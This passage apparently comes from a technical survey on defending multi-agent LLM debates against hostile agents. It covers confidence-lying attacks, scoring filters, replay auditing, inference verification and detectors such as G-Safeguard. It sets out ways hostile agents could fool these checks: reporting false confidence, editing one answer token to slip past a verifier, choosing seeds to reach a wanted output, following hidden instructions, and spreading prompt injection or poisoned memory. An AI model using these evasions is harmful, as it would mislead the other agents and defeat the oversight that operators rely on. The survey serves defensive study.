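If agents may lie about their confidence, the method does much worse than a plain vote. Suppose agents 1 to 4 back B with confidence 0.9 and agent 6 backs C with a false 1.0. The honest agents see a more confident neighbour and adopt C. Even if they all kept B, C would win the final step with a single supporter, because its average confidence is 1.0. One liar is enough in a fully connected group of any size, unless an honest agent also reports complete certainty. Writing a false number is less likely to work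 against the probe, but the probe needs access to the internals of every agent's model. An attacker who controls an agent's machine could send false activations as easily as false confidence.

### Scoring answers at the receiving end

In Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), the scoring filter from *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* introduced in the previous section, each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself rather than relying on what they report about themselves. Every agent first answers alone and scores its own answer. In each round, its model solves the problem again independently and scores the neighbours' answers. The agent then drops up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that scored below its own, where F is the assumed maximum number of Byzantine neighbours. It reads the remaining answers, sorted by score, and revises its own. The agent is prompted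 to prefer high-scoring answers but to keep its own answer if it believes that answer is correct.

With the scoring, a six-round debate among seven agents takes 91 model calls, compared with 49 for an ordinary debate of the same length and seven for a vote without discussion.

The experiments compared SAC with CP-WBFT when a hostile agent always reported a confidence of 1.0. Most groups had four agents with a strong model, two honest agents with a weak model and one hostile agent. The group in the last row of the table had three hostile agents and no weak ones. The figures are the strong agents' accuracy before discussion and after six rounds, when every agent hears all the others. The last two tests are high-school mathematics competitions.

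| Questions | Strong agents' model | With CP-WBFT | With SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 problems from MATH | GPT-4o-mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6-sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

Under CP-WBFT, agents that had solved the problem replaced their answers with a worthless one, as expected from the arithmetic above. SAC prevented nearly all of that damage, and the weak agents gained between 3 and 13 points in the four tests that included them. The strong agents still lost accuracy in four of the five tests, so for them SAC mostly limited the harm from talking to the others.

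The HMMT result is the only one with a 2026 frontier model. All four honest agents solved every problem before the discussion began, so a majority vote over the first answers would have been right every time, by four votes to three, and would have used a fraction of the computation. After six rounds of SAC, the majority of the honest agents was right on only 93.3% of the problems. Voting on first answers works only when most agents can solve the problem alone, so that condition is worth checking before running a debate.

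Three hostile agents out of seven exceed the classical limit here too. SAC can tolerate them because it does not guarantee that the honest agents will agree. The honest agents may finish with different answers, and someone still has to count those answers.

The hostile agents in these tests were also easy to recognise. Every round, they repeated stored answers that a weak model had given to some other question. A competent model should have little trouble scoring such answers, but it would have more trouble with a plausible derivation that contains one wrong step.

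### What the retention guarantee covers

SAC guarantees that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. The proof is short if the receiving agent is itself reliable. Suppose it kept a Byzantine neighbour's answer that scored below every reliable agent's answer. That answer scored below the agent's own, so it was a candidate for removal. The filter drops the F lowest candidates, so it must have dropped F other answers that scored as low or lower. Those also scored below every reliable agent's answer, so they came from Byzantine neighbours too. That makes F + 1 Byzantine neighbours, one more than the assumption allows.

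The property is stated for every receiver, but the proof fails if the receiver is faulty. This is an ordinary case, since *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* counts weak honest agents as faulty. In the seven-agent debate, agent 5 answered D by mistake, so F = 3 covers it and the two hostile agents. If agent 5 scores its own answer at 0.2, C at 0.3 and B at 0.6, the filter drops nothing, because nothing scores below 0.2. Agent 5 then keeps both arguments for C even though every reliable answer scored higher, and the guarantee fails with only two hostile neighbours.

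Sparse networks add another gap because the assumption of at most F Byzantine neighbours applies only to non-Byzantine agents, so a Byzantine agent may have more than F Byzantine neighbours.

An overconfident agent has the opposite problem. Suppose agent 5 scores its own answer, D, at 0.9, the two C answers at 0.5 and the four B answers at 0.3. All six neighbours' answers then score below its own. The filter drops the three lowest, which are all B, and agent 5 revises its answer after reading two arguments for C and one for B. The guarantee holds, because nothing agent 5 kept scored below 0.3, but it is not useful here. The paper identifies such overconfidence as a key way the method could fail.

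Even with a reliable receiver, the guarantee depends on accurate scores, and models much stronger than most of those in the SAC experiments misjudge answers. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025), eight honest evaluators, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, and one hostile evaluator scored ten answers to one question. The three answers with the highest combined scores were correct, but the fourth, at 83.0, was wrong and outranked two correct answers that scored 80.4 and 55.6.

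### Separate evaluators and weighted votes

Those scores come from DecentLLMs, in which worker agents answer without talking to each other. Separate evaluator agents each score every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as factual errors and faulty logic. Ordinary code then combines each answer's score sheets by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, and selects the answer with the highest combined score. A few extreme score sheets move a geometric median much less than they move an average.

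Jo started with eight honest evaluators and added hostile ones that gave full marks to a hostile worker and zero to everyone else. The system kept choosing an honest worker's answer with up to six hostile evaluators and failed with seven, although honest evaluators still outnumbered them eight to seven. As with SAC, the bad answers were easy to spot, because the hostile workers inserted advertisements and changed numbers at random. Jo notes that these clear signs of malice kept the scores low.

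DecentLLMs answered 71 of 100 exam questions correctly, compared with 64 and 50 for two forms of voting on a leader's proposal. This comparison is weak evidence because Jo did not run the voting systems, but assumed that the leader would propose an answer of a certain middling rank. The argument against leaders is more convincing on speed, because each round wasted by a hostile leader means waiting again for language models to respond. Without a leader, reaching a decision took about 221 seconds regardless of how many agents were hostile.

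*A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a leader, which sends its answer to the other agents. Each follower votes for that answer unless it rates its own answer higher. Votes are weighted by past answer quality and trust, and the answer passes if more than two-thirds of the total weight supports it. The system's tolerance for hostile agents therefore depends on how much weight they hold rather than how many there are. An agent that behaves well until it has earned a third of the weight can then block any decision on its own.

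Luo and colleagues report that their method reaches consensus more often than PBFT. But they simulated the voting and drew the trust values from assumed probability distributions, so the result does not show that trust scores would track real attackers. They also had 15 volunteers rate instructions for avoiding 20 traffic accidents. The instructions that won the weighted vote averaged 92 points out of 100, compared with 86 to 88 for those from the four individual models, but none of the models in that test was hostile.

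### What belongs in code and what stays with the model

Anand and Pappas offer the clearest comparison between prompting and programming, because the same model played the same game with and without the filter, a sorting routine that edited the model's inputs. When small models were only asked to agree, they did so unreliably, even if all the agents were honest. The filter brought agreement close to 100%. The lesson for a debate is to put the agreement logic in ordinary code outside the models. The code can collect the answers, count them, apply the quorum and end the rounds, and no argument in a message will change how it does so.

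An agreement rule run in code can still produce bad results if the rule is bad or the numbers it receives are poor. CP-WBFT compares confidence values with simple arithmetic, and this led four agents that had solved every competition problem to abandon most of their answers. In the number game, the rule's inputs are the proposals, and the agents only have to agree. In a debate, the group has to judge between answers such as B and C. SAC and DecentLLMs leave that judgement to language models and use code for the sorting and averaging.

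Majority voting fails when most of the agents are hostile. In *MADBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran five-agent debates, using GPT-4o by default, in which three agents colluded on the same wrong answer. The colluders would have won every majority vote, but in these debates another language model, the orchestrator, reads the final arguments and writes the group's answer. The attack made the group's answer wrong on 28.3% of the questions it had answered correctly without an attack. Only 3.3% of the honest agents that started with a correct answer changed to a wrong one. A model that weighs arguments can therefore produce the right answer even when most of the agents are hostile. But the orchestrator is also a single point of failure, and *MADBench* includes attacks in which it is compromised and ignores what the agents have said.

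Most of these rules were tested against adversaries they handle well: the trimming filter against extreme numbers, CP-WBFT against agents that report their confidence truthfully, and the scoring methods against off-topic answers or advertisements. When Ju and colleagues tried trimming, CP-WBFT and SAC against their trained persuader in a debate, each recovered only part of the lost accuracy, and in a number game SAC made agreement rarer even without an attack. SAC's prompts include a warning to every agent that some of the responses may be malicious. This warning may explain the drop, since Berdoz and colleagues also found less agreement when they warned agents about absent adversaries.

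Nearly all the models in these experiments were small or already old when the results appeared. The gap between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B suggests stronger models would do much better at the number game. But the only test with a 2026 frontier model, GPT-5.6-sol on HMMT, gives little reason to expect capable agents to make up for a poor agreement rule. Under CP-WBFT, agents that had solved every problem correctly ended up solving only one in ten.

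## Deterministic replicas, replay and proof of a fault

The scoring rules rate agents by the quality of their answers, so they work only as well as the models that do the scoring. Distributed systems engineers can also catch bad members without judging their answers, by checking whether each member ran the program it was supposed to run. If that program is deterministic (it always gives the same output for the same input), a failed check proves a fault to anyone who repeats it. Language models don't normally give exactly the same output each time for the same input, although recent work has brought them close.

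### What determinism provides

State machine replication works, as He and Yu explain, because good replicas that have logged the same requests in the same order reach equivalent states. Suppose seven replicas of a bank ledger process the same deposits, and six report a balance of 100 while one reports 90. If at most two replicas are faulty, the one that reported 90 must be faulty.

An auditor can also check a replica against itself by replay, which means running the computation again with the same program, starting state and inputs. Any difference from the recorded output is evidence of a fault. Replay suits a debate better than comparing agents with each other, because the agents may run different models under different instructions, so nobody expects their first answers to match. If agent 5 answered D but gave B when rerun on the same question, that would be suspicious only if agent 5 reliably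 repeats its answers.

### Small departures from determinism

Even ordinary programs are not fully deterministic. A file server stamps each changed file with the time from its own clock, so seven replicas would record seven slightly different times. In PBFT, the leader chooses the time and attaches it to the request, and the replicas agree on both together. A hostile leader could still propose the same absurd time to every replica, so each one runs a deterministic check on the proposal before accepting it. When a service needs a value that doesn't depend on the leader alone, the leader collects proposals from 2f + 1 replicas, and every replica computes the final value from them, for example by taking the median. With five proposals, at most two of them hostile, the median always lies within the range of the honest proposals.

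Rodrigues, Castro and Liskov (2001), in *BASE*, extended this approach to replicas that run different software. The standard for network file systems, for example, allows each implementation to define its own file handles, the labels that clients use to refer to files. Rodrigues and colleagues wrote a common specification that settles such details, and wrapped each program in a layer of code that translates its behaviour to match. They built a file service whose replicas can run different file systems, and a database whose replicas all ran the same non-deterministic program. The main attraction of using different programs is that they are less likely to fail together. But if their behaviour differs greatly, the wrapper has to do so much translation that it adds heavy overhead and is likely to introduce new bugs.

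*Non-Determinism in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Replication* (Cachin, Schubert and Vukolic, 2016) proposes Sieve, a protocol that filters out non-deterministic operations so that the non-faulty replicas never diverge. In a debate, such a filter would reject nearly every message, because two runs of the same agent rarely produce the same paragraph.

A fault-tolerant protocol can include random choices. In Ben-Or's protocol of 1983, members flip coins when the votes leave them undecided, and they reach agreement with probability 1 even when message delays have no limit, which no deterministic algorithm can guarantee. But each flip has only two permitted outcomes and happens at a known step, and the rest of a member's behaviour is fixed and can be checked. A language model that chooses its words at random could write almost anything, so very few messages are impossible for an honest agent.

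### PeerReview: logs, witnesses and replay

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, turned replay into a general system for networks whose members don't trust each other. Each member, or node, can sign messages. The other nodes hold a copy of the program it is supposed to run, and a few of them act as its witnesses. The system works as follows:

1. **Logging.** Each node keeps a log of everything it receives and sends. Every entry comes with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from that entry and the previous hash, so changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint.
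2. **Commitment.** When a node sends a message, it attaches a signed statement of its latest log fingerprint. The receiver logs the message and returns a signed statement of its own. Neither can later deny the exchange or alter its earlier entries without contradicting its signature.
3. **Consistency.** Nodes forward these signed statements to the witnesses of whoever signed them. The witnesses then ask the node for the log entries that connect the statements. A node that showed one log to agent 1 and a different log to agent 2 cannot produce a single chain that fits both.
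4. **Audit.** A witness loads a recent snapshot of the node's state into its own copy of the program, feeds in the logged inputs and compares the outputs with the logged ones. Any difference is proof of a fault.
5. **Challenge.** If a node doesn't answer, its witnesses mark it as suspected and repeat the request. The suspicion ends when the node answers.
6. **Evidence transfer.** Other nodes collect the proofs and unanswered challenges from the witnesses and check them for themselves.

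PeerReview therefore distinguishes a node that is *exposed*, because there is proof against it, from one that is only *suspected*. A correct node is never exposed and never stays suspected forever. An attacker who delays a correct node's messages can make it look suspicious only until they arrive, which avoids the danger that led Castro and Liskov to reject expulsion. Correct nodes can refuse to deal with a node while it is under suspicion, which amounts to quarantine.

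PeerReview also doesn't need a majority of correct nodes. Each node and its witnesses only need to include at least one correct node. If at most two agents are faulty, two witnesses per agent are enough, because any group of three then includes a correct one. However, PeerReview detects faults but does not mask them, so a bad message has already affected a correct node by the time the fault is detected. To keep a hostile argument out of the other agents' prompts in a debate, the audit must finish before the next round begins.

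Haeberlen and colleagues first describe a simplified design in which all messages pass through one trusted party. They call this unrealistic for the internet, but it fits many multi-agent debates well. If a trusted program relays every message, its records can replace the signed logs. Agents run by different organisations would need the full protocol.

In one test on a peer-to-peer email system, three faulty nodes claimed that a stored item did not exist. PeerReview exposed them after their first false reply, and the system restored the item from its archive. The overhead depended on the application. Signing and checking messages raised the time for an empty file-server request from 78 microseconds to about 1.6 milliseconds. With two witnesses per server, throughput fell to about a third, since each server also replayed the work of two others. In the email system, five witnesses per node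 raised average traffic from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second. Signatures would add little overhead to a debate, but two witnesses that fully regenerated an agent's answers would triple the number of model calls.

PeerReview assumes determinism, but Haeberlen and colleagues show how to handle common exceptions. They store the seed of a random-number generator with the snapshot so replay produces the same random numbers, and they log clock readings along with other inputs. Making a Linux file system repeatable took a 467-line patch.

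### Which faults leave evidence

Haeberlen and Kuznetsov (2009), in *The Fault Detection Problem*, asked which faults any such system can detect, and divided all possible faults into four classes:

- **Commission faults:** a node sends something that no correct node would have sent.
- **Omission faults:** a node fails to send something it was required to send.
- **Ambiguous faults:** the correct nodes know that somebody is faulty, but cannot be sure that the culprit is among a given set of suspects.
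- **Non-observable faults:** everything the correct nodes have seen is consistent with nobody being faulty.

They proved that only commission and omission faults can be detected, where detection means eventually identifying a faulty suspect without permanently accusing correct nodes. In their example of ambiguity, two nodes each send a number between 1 and 10 to a third, which reports the sum to a recipient. If it reports 23, at least one of the three is faulty, but the recipient cannot tell which.

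Omissions are harder to handle than commissions because there is no self-contained proof that a message was never sent, as it may still be on its way. In the worst case, detecting commission faults takes f + 2 messages for every message of the original program, and detecting omissions takes 3f + 4. With two faulty members, commissions take four messages and omissions take ten. If all correct nodes must also agree on whom to suspect of an omission, and more than about half of the nodes may be faulty, the figure rises to (n − 1)², or 36 in a group of seven with four faulty members. Omissions are much easier to handle with a known deadline, because a message that misses it can be treated as omitted. A central program that runs the rounds can set that deadline.

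This classification explains why replay is difficult for language models. In Haeberlen and Kuznetsov's model, each node runs a deterministic algorithm but may also receive local inputs that the other nodes never see. An agent's private prompt and the randomness used to choose its words are both local inputs. If agent 6 argues for C, the fault is non-observable, because some prompt and sequence of random choices would have led an honest agent to write the same text. Fixing the prompt and the random choices in advance rules out that explanation, so the same message can become a commission fault.

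### Why a language model's outputs vary

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it gives every possible token a score, and a sampling program picks one at random, favouring high scores. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the program always picks the highest-scoring token, and at higher temperatures a fixed seed should make it repeat the same random choices. In practice, outputs can still differ between runs in both cases.

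The remaining variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them affects the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives an extreme example: adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The lab also multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) and got exactly the same result every time. A GPU runs thousands of calculations in parallel, and these finish in an unpredictable order, but the lab found that this is not the main reason the order of addition varies, as many engineers had assumed it was.

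Instead, the results depend on how many requests the server processes together. The server groups requests into batches to save time, and the batch size depends on how busy other users are keeping it. The kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. This changes the tokens' scores slightly and occasionally reverses the order of two that are nearly tied. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the agent's answer may then differ.

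*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model, run 1,000 times on the same input and always choosing the highest-scoring token, produced 80 different outputs. The paper adds that in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network, other users' requests in the same batch can also affect which parts process a token.

The model may also change. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a market in which requests pass through resellers and aggregators, and nothing proves that the advertised model wrote the answer. A provider can save money by using a smaller model, an older version or a heavily quantised one, whose numbers are stored less precisely. Karvonen and colleagues report that when Moonshot AI compared companies serving its Kimi K2 model, some reached only 61% to 72% similarity to the reference version in how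 they called tools. Changes can also be accidental. A bug at Anthropic stopped the most likely tokens from being chosen, and nobody detected it for weeks. Replay could reveal such deviations, but it would not establish whether the agent's owner or the company supplying the model was responsible.

### Making outputs exactly repeatable

If the kernels add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, the variation from server load disappears. Thinking Machines Lab calls such kernels batch-invariant. According to an account of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, these kernels reduced the number of different completions to one but increased the time for a task from 26 seconds to 42.

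LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster deterministic mode for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. Users can set a seed for each request, which makes outputs repeatable even at temperatures above zero. In one test with prompts that shared parts of a long text, 50 trials in normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode always produced one. The average slowdown was about 34%. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility, and it did not yet support mixture-of-experts models.

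Exact repeatability also requires the same type of GPU and the same software versions. This is fairly easy for an operator that runs every agent on its own machines, but much harder for witnesses at other organisations. To replay a model, witnesses also need its weights, the learned numbers that define it, so replaying a debate among closed commercial models would require the companies' help.

### Checking within a tolerance

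Karvonen and colleagues developed a check that allows for harmless rounding differences. The party running the model and the verifier use the same seed and declared settings. The verifier runs the original input and the claimed output through its own copy of the model in one pass, and works out which token it would have chosen at each position. Each choice is based on the claimed text up to that point, so one mismatch does not disturb the comparison of later tokens. Processing existing text this way often achieves three to five times the throughput of generating it, so checking a message should take much less computing time than generating it again.

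The sampling method adds random noise to the score of every token and picks the highest total. If ℓᵢ is the model's score for token i, T is the temperature and gᵢ is the noise, the total is

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ.

The seed fixes the noise, so the verifier can calculate the same totals apart from rounding. If the agent claims token c where the verifier would have chosen v, the difference between their totals, z_v − z_c, measures how suspicious the claim is. Suppose the verifier would have chosen B, with a total of 12.40, but the agent wrote C. Rounding may explain this if C's total is 12.38, but is very unlikely to if it is 7.10. The verifier caps very large differences, averages over many tokens, and compares the average with a threshold set from runs known to be honest.

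In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, the method could tell the declared model from a version quantised to 4 bits with an AUROC above 0.999. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random bad item above a random good one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Karvonen and colleagues measured it only at settings that flag at most 1% of honest samples. Smaller deviations took more text to detect, typically 1,000 to 5,000 tokens if the model stored its working memory less precisely. For one mixture-of-experts model running on different types of GPU, the standard version of the test could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0.

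A message that an attacker wrote by hand, or generated under secret instructions, should usually be easier to catch than quantisation, because many more of its tokens would differ. Even using the wrong seed with the right model was detectable after 100 to 500 tokens. But Karvonen and colleagues designed the method to find persistent problems with a provider, which show up across many samples, whereas an attacker in a debate may need to cheat only once. If agent 6 lets its model write an honest argument for B and changes only the final letter to C, it alters one token. Rounding differences alone could produce up to six mismatches in a 300-token message, so the altered token may barely change the average.

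The verifier should therefore check the answer token separately. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) defines a suitable measure, the probability that the fixed seed produces a particular token given the normal variation in the model's calculations. If that probability is near zero for C, the verifier can detect the edit. If B and C were almost tied, no such test can tell an edit from an honest difference, although an honest agent might then have answered C anyway.

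The seed must also come from outside the agent. Otherwise, a hostile agent could run the model with many seeds and submit a chosen answer with the seed that produced it. If the model answers C one time in ten, trying 22 seeds gives a 90% chance of producing C at least once, and the message would pass every replay. A trusted program can assign the seeds, or, without one, agents could use a verifiable random function, a cryptographic method that produces a random-looking number with proof that its owner did not choose it freely. Cachin and colleagues use such functions in another of their protocols.

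Karvonen and colleagues also tested a version that compares compressed records of the model's internal activations instead of its choice of tokens. It detected 4-bit quantisation from two tokens and did not need a shared seed. However, it only establishes that the declared model processed the text. This is useful against a company that cuts costs by running a cheaper model, but it does little against an agent that lies, because an attacker could write an argument for C, run it through the correct model and submit genuine activations.

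Allowing a tolerance also weakens the verdict, because a statistical test will sometimes flag a correct agent, whereas PeerReview never exposes a correct node. Checking seven agents over three rounds takes 21 tests. If each test wrongly flags an honest message 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, there is a 19% chance of at least one false flag in the debate. A stricter threshold would reduce this risk but miss more real faults. A flag is therefore better treated as a reason for quarantine than as proof of a fault.

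There are alternatives for members who cannot run the model themselves. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, list three kinds of proof that a computation was done correctly:

- **Zero-knowledge proofs** are mathematical certificates that others can check without repeating the computation. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with seven billion parameters. At that rate, a proof for a 300-token message would take about nine days.
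- **Fraud proofs** let a result stand unless somebody shows that it is wrong within a set period. In a debate, this period would have to end before the next round or, at the latest, before the vote.
- **Hardware attestation** relies on a protected part of the machine to sign a statement about which program it ran, so everyone has to trust the hardware and its manufacturer.

*One Token Is Enough* describes a less demanding way to check a model's identity. The verifier repeatedly asks an everyday question with a one-token answer, and compares how often each answer appears with how often the advertised model should give it. This can reveal that a service usually runs a different model, but it cannot show how agent 6 produced a particular argument.

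### Comparing answers instead of wording

Two honest agents may word the same answer differently, just as two file systems may label the same file differently. BASE solves this problem with a common form, and a debate can do the same by asking agents to fill in fields such as answer, confidence and evidence. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that can certify agreement on meaning as well as on a label. Its agents agree on a deterministic function of such fields, not on the text itself. When Xu, Ounis and colleagues made the output format stricter, differences between honest agents shrank twenty-fold, but those introduced by attacks stayed the same.

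With fields, a rerun can word its argument differently and still give the same letter, but the letter may also change between runs. Without a seed, the auditor can only run the agent many times and see how often it gives the recorded answer. Suppose agent 6 answered C, and none of 44 reruns on the same input gives C. If the declared agent answered C at least one time in ten, the chance of this would be less than 1%. This is good evidence against agent 6, but it took 44 model calls, and an honest agent may occasionally give a rare answer.

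The fields also leave out most of what the other agents read. Agent 6 could enter B in the answer field and argue for C in its text. Comparing only the letters would miss this, and the argument could still persuade agents 4 and 5. The program could prevent this by passing on only the fields, but that would remove most of the discussion that debate is supposed to benefit from.

### Which evidence convicts which fault

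The table lists what an operator could establish about an agent in a debate. "Replay" means rerunning the declared model with the logged input and an assigned seed. It gives proof if outputs are exactly repeatable, and statistical evidence if the check needs a tolerance.

| Fault | Evidence required | Repeatable outputs needed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending B to some agents and C to others in the same round | Both signed messages | No | Proof |
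| Altering the log or keeping two versions | Signed fingerprints that fit no single log | No | Proof |
| Sending nothing | An unanswered challenge | No | Suspicion, or an established failure if a trusted program enforces a deadline |
| Running a different model | Replay | Yes | Proof or statistical evidence |
| Editing the model's answer | Replay, with a separate check of the answer token | Yes | Proof or statistical evidence |
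| Following hidden instructions | A prompt committed in advance, and replay | Yes | Proof or statistical evidence, if the instructions changed the output |
| Misreporting what a web page or tool returned | An independent record of the response | No | Not provable by replay alone |
| Repeating false content from a poisoned input | None against the agent | – | Replay clears the agent |
| Giving a false answer that the declared model really produced | None | – | Not provable by replay |

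Contradictory messages are the easiest fault to prove, even when the agents' outputs are completely unpredictable. If each agent must generate one answer per round and send it to everyone, two different signed answers from the same agent in the same round prove that it broke the rule. The signatures must cover the question and the round number, because an agent may legitimately change its answer between rounds. Each agent must also save its answer and resend it if a message gets lost. If its software generates a new answer instead, an honest agent may sign two different answers and be judged faulty.

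To make hidden instructions detectable, each agent commits to its prompt before the debate by publishing a hash of it. The hash does not reveal the prompt, but the agent cannot later present a different one. An auditor then asks for the prompt, checks it against the hash and replays the agent's messages. If agent 6 also followed a secret instruction to argue for C, a replay with the committed prompt should give a different output. The auditor has to see the full prompt, however, and real prompts often contain private information, which Haeberlen and colleagues warn against including in anything that others can audit.

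The commitment does not ensure that the prompt is harmless. If agent 6 commits to a prompt that tells it to argue for C, replay will confirm that it did what it declared. Haeberlen and colleagues describe this as the difference between the letter and the spirit of the law. Their system detects departures from a specification, but a specification may permit bad behaviour, so somebody has to read the prompt and decide whether to allow it.

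Replay also misses false reports about the outside world. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. Replaying its program with the false reading produces the same false report, and only other information, such as reports from nearby stations or a satellite image, can expose it. An agent can similarly invent a search result and enter it in its log. The operator can detect this by sending all tool calls through a program that keeps its own record of the responses.

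Replay is least helpful when an attacker corrupts an honest agent through what it reads. Suppose agent 6 was honest, visited a web page containing hidden instructions and then argued for C. Its log contains the page, its model and prompt are the declared ones, and the replay produces the same argument for C. By PeerReview's standard the agent is correct, because it did what its program does with that input. But it will probably keep arguing for C as long as the page stays in its context. The same applies to agents 4 and 5, which read the arguments for C and changed their answers. If agents 6 and 7 are hostile only because of their declared prompts, all seven agents pass replay, and C still wins by four votes to three.

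## Suspecting an agent from its messages

Replay can clear an agent whose messages still look suspicious. Agents 6 and 7 argue for C in every round whatever the others say, and a program that reads the whole debate may detect this but be unable to prove that either agent broke a rule. Such detectors score every agent and flag those whose score passes a threshold. They will flag some honest agents and miss some hostile ones.

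### How G-Safeguard picks out an agent

The usual point of comparison for such detectors is G-Safeguard, in which Wang and colleagues stop delivering the messages of flagged agents. After each round, it goes through these steps:

1. A small text model turns everything an agent has written so far into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings.
2. The system builds a graph of the debate. Each agent is a point that carries its own embedding, and each link between two agents carries an embedding of the messages sent along it.
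3. A graph neural network adjusts each agent's numbers using those of the agents it hears from and the messages on the links. The result reflects both what the agent wrote and what it read.
4. A classifier converts the result into a probability that the agent is compromised.
5. Before the next round, the system deletes the outgoing links of every agent it flags.

Wang and colleagues trained the network on debates among GPT-4o-mini agents in which they knew who the attackers were. They then used it unchanged on groups running other models. Their attack success rate is the share of agents that behave maliciously or answer wrongly, not the share of debates that end badly. It includes ordinary mistakes, so the fairest comparison is with the opening round, when the attack has had the least time to spread. These are some of the results for groups with randomly chosen links:

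| Attack | Agents' model | Opening round | Round three, no defence | Round three, G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected prompts, commonsense questions | GPT-4o-mini | 28.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| Injected prompts, commonsense questions | DeepSeek-V3 | 23.8% | 76.3% | 32.2% |
| Poisoned memory | Llama 3.1 70B | 10.7% | 44.7% | 17.0% |
| Tool attack | GPT-4o-mini | 3.3% | 26.2% | 3.3% |
| Tool attack | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |

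In most settings, the defence kept the rate close to its opening level. After training on groups of eight, it also cut the round-three rate in a group of 65 from 50.8% to 11.5%. However, as in the last row of the table, tool attacks with Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded more often with G-Safeguard than without it, and this held in all four network structures. Wang and colleagues do not explain this, but a detector that silences honest agents by mistake could have this effect.

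### A flagged agent still votes

G-Safeguard removes only a flagged agent's outgoing links. In these experiments, the agents decide the answer by majority vote, and Wang and colleagues mention no rule for excluding flagged agents, so a flagged agent's vote appears to count as much as any other agent's.

If the system flags agents 6 and 7 in the seven-agent debate right after round one, the other agents never read their arguments, and B should win by at least four votes to two. If the system flags them after round two, agent 5 has already switched to C. Agent 4 may now stay with B, since it sees only one agent backing C instead of three, and B wins by four to three. But if agent 5's argument persuades agent 4, C wins by four to three because the two flagged agents' votes still count. Without those votes, B would have won by three to two.

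Cutting the links also does nothing about agent 5's change of mind, which later systems such as INFA-Guard, PropGuard and SAIGuard try to repair.

### Learning without examples of attacks

A detector that learns from labelled attackers may recognise only the kinds of attack it has seen. In *BlindGuard*, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one such detector, G-Safeguard, on injected prompts and tested it on poisoned memory. Its AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.64, not far above guessing. In their main tests, where G-Safeguard had labelled examples to learn from, it scored at least 0.94.

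Their own detector, BlindGuard, learns only from debates without attackers. It describes each agent by combining the embedding of its message with the average embeddings of its neighbours and of the whole group. During training, it adds random noise to some agents' embeddings and treats those agents as attackers. In use, it gives an agent a higher suspicion score the more its description differs from those of the other agents. On the same test with poisoned memory, BlindGuard reached an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.79. Across the main tests, its AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.94 and was lowest on maths questions.

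BlindGuard also added only about two seconds to a three-round debate that took about 32 seconds, whereas Self-Anchored Consensus nearly doubled the number of model calls.

Miao and colleagues compromised three agents in every test, and BlindGuard always flagged the three highest-scoring agents. An operator would not normally know how many attackers there are. In the seven-agent debate, flagging three agents would silence at least one honest agent, and in a debate without attackers it would silence three. Miao and colleagues also tried a fixed threshold, which worked about as well in five of eight comparisons. In the other three, the attack success rate was five to six percentage points higher with the threshold.

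A score based on how much an agent differs from the group depends on most of the group being honest. In round one, agent 5 is the only one to answer D, so it may look more suspicious than agents 6 and 7, which agree with each other. By round three, four agents are arguing for C. If the answer strongly influences the embeddings, agents 1, 2 and 3 now stand out, even though they are the only ones still right.

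Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, also train their detector, XG-Guard, on attack-free debates. They argue that a single embedding for a whole message can hide the few words that matter, so XG-Guard embeds each token as well as each message. It averages the results over all agents to get the theme of the debate, then measures how far each agent strays from it. Its AUROC was between 0.87 and 0.996 on tests where BlindGuard's was between 0.56 and 0.94.

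An operator can also use the token scores to see which words raised suspicion. In one example, XG-Guard highlighted the phrase "should be accepted as accurate", although it sometimes highlights punctuation. When Pan and colleagues replaced their weighting of the two levels with a simple average, the AUROC for tool attacks in a tree-shaped network fell from 0.996 to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. Unlike G-Safeguard, XG-Guard cuts a flagged agent's links in both directions. In these tests it always flagged exactly three agents, as BlindGuard did.

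### Signals from inside the model

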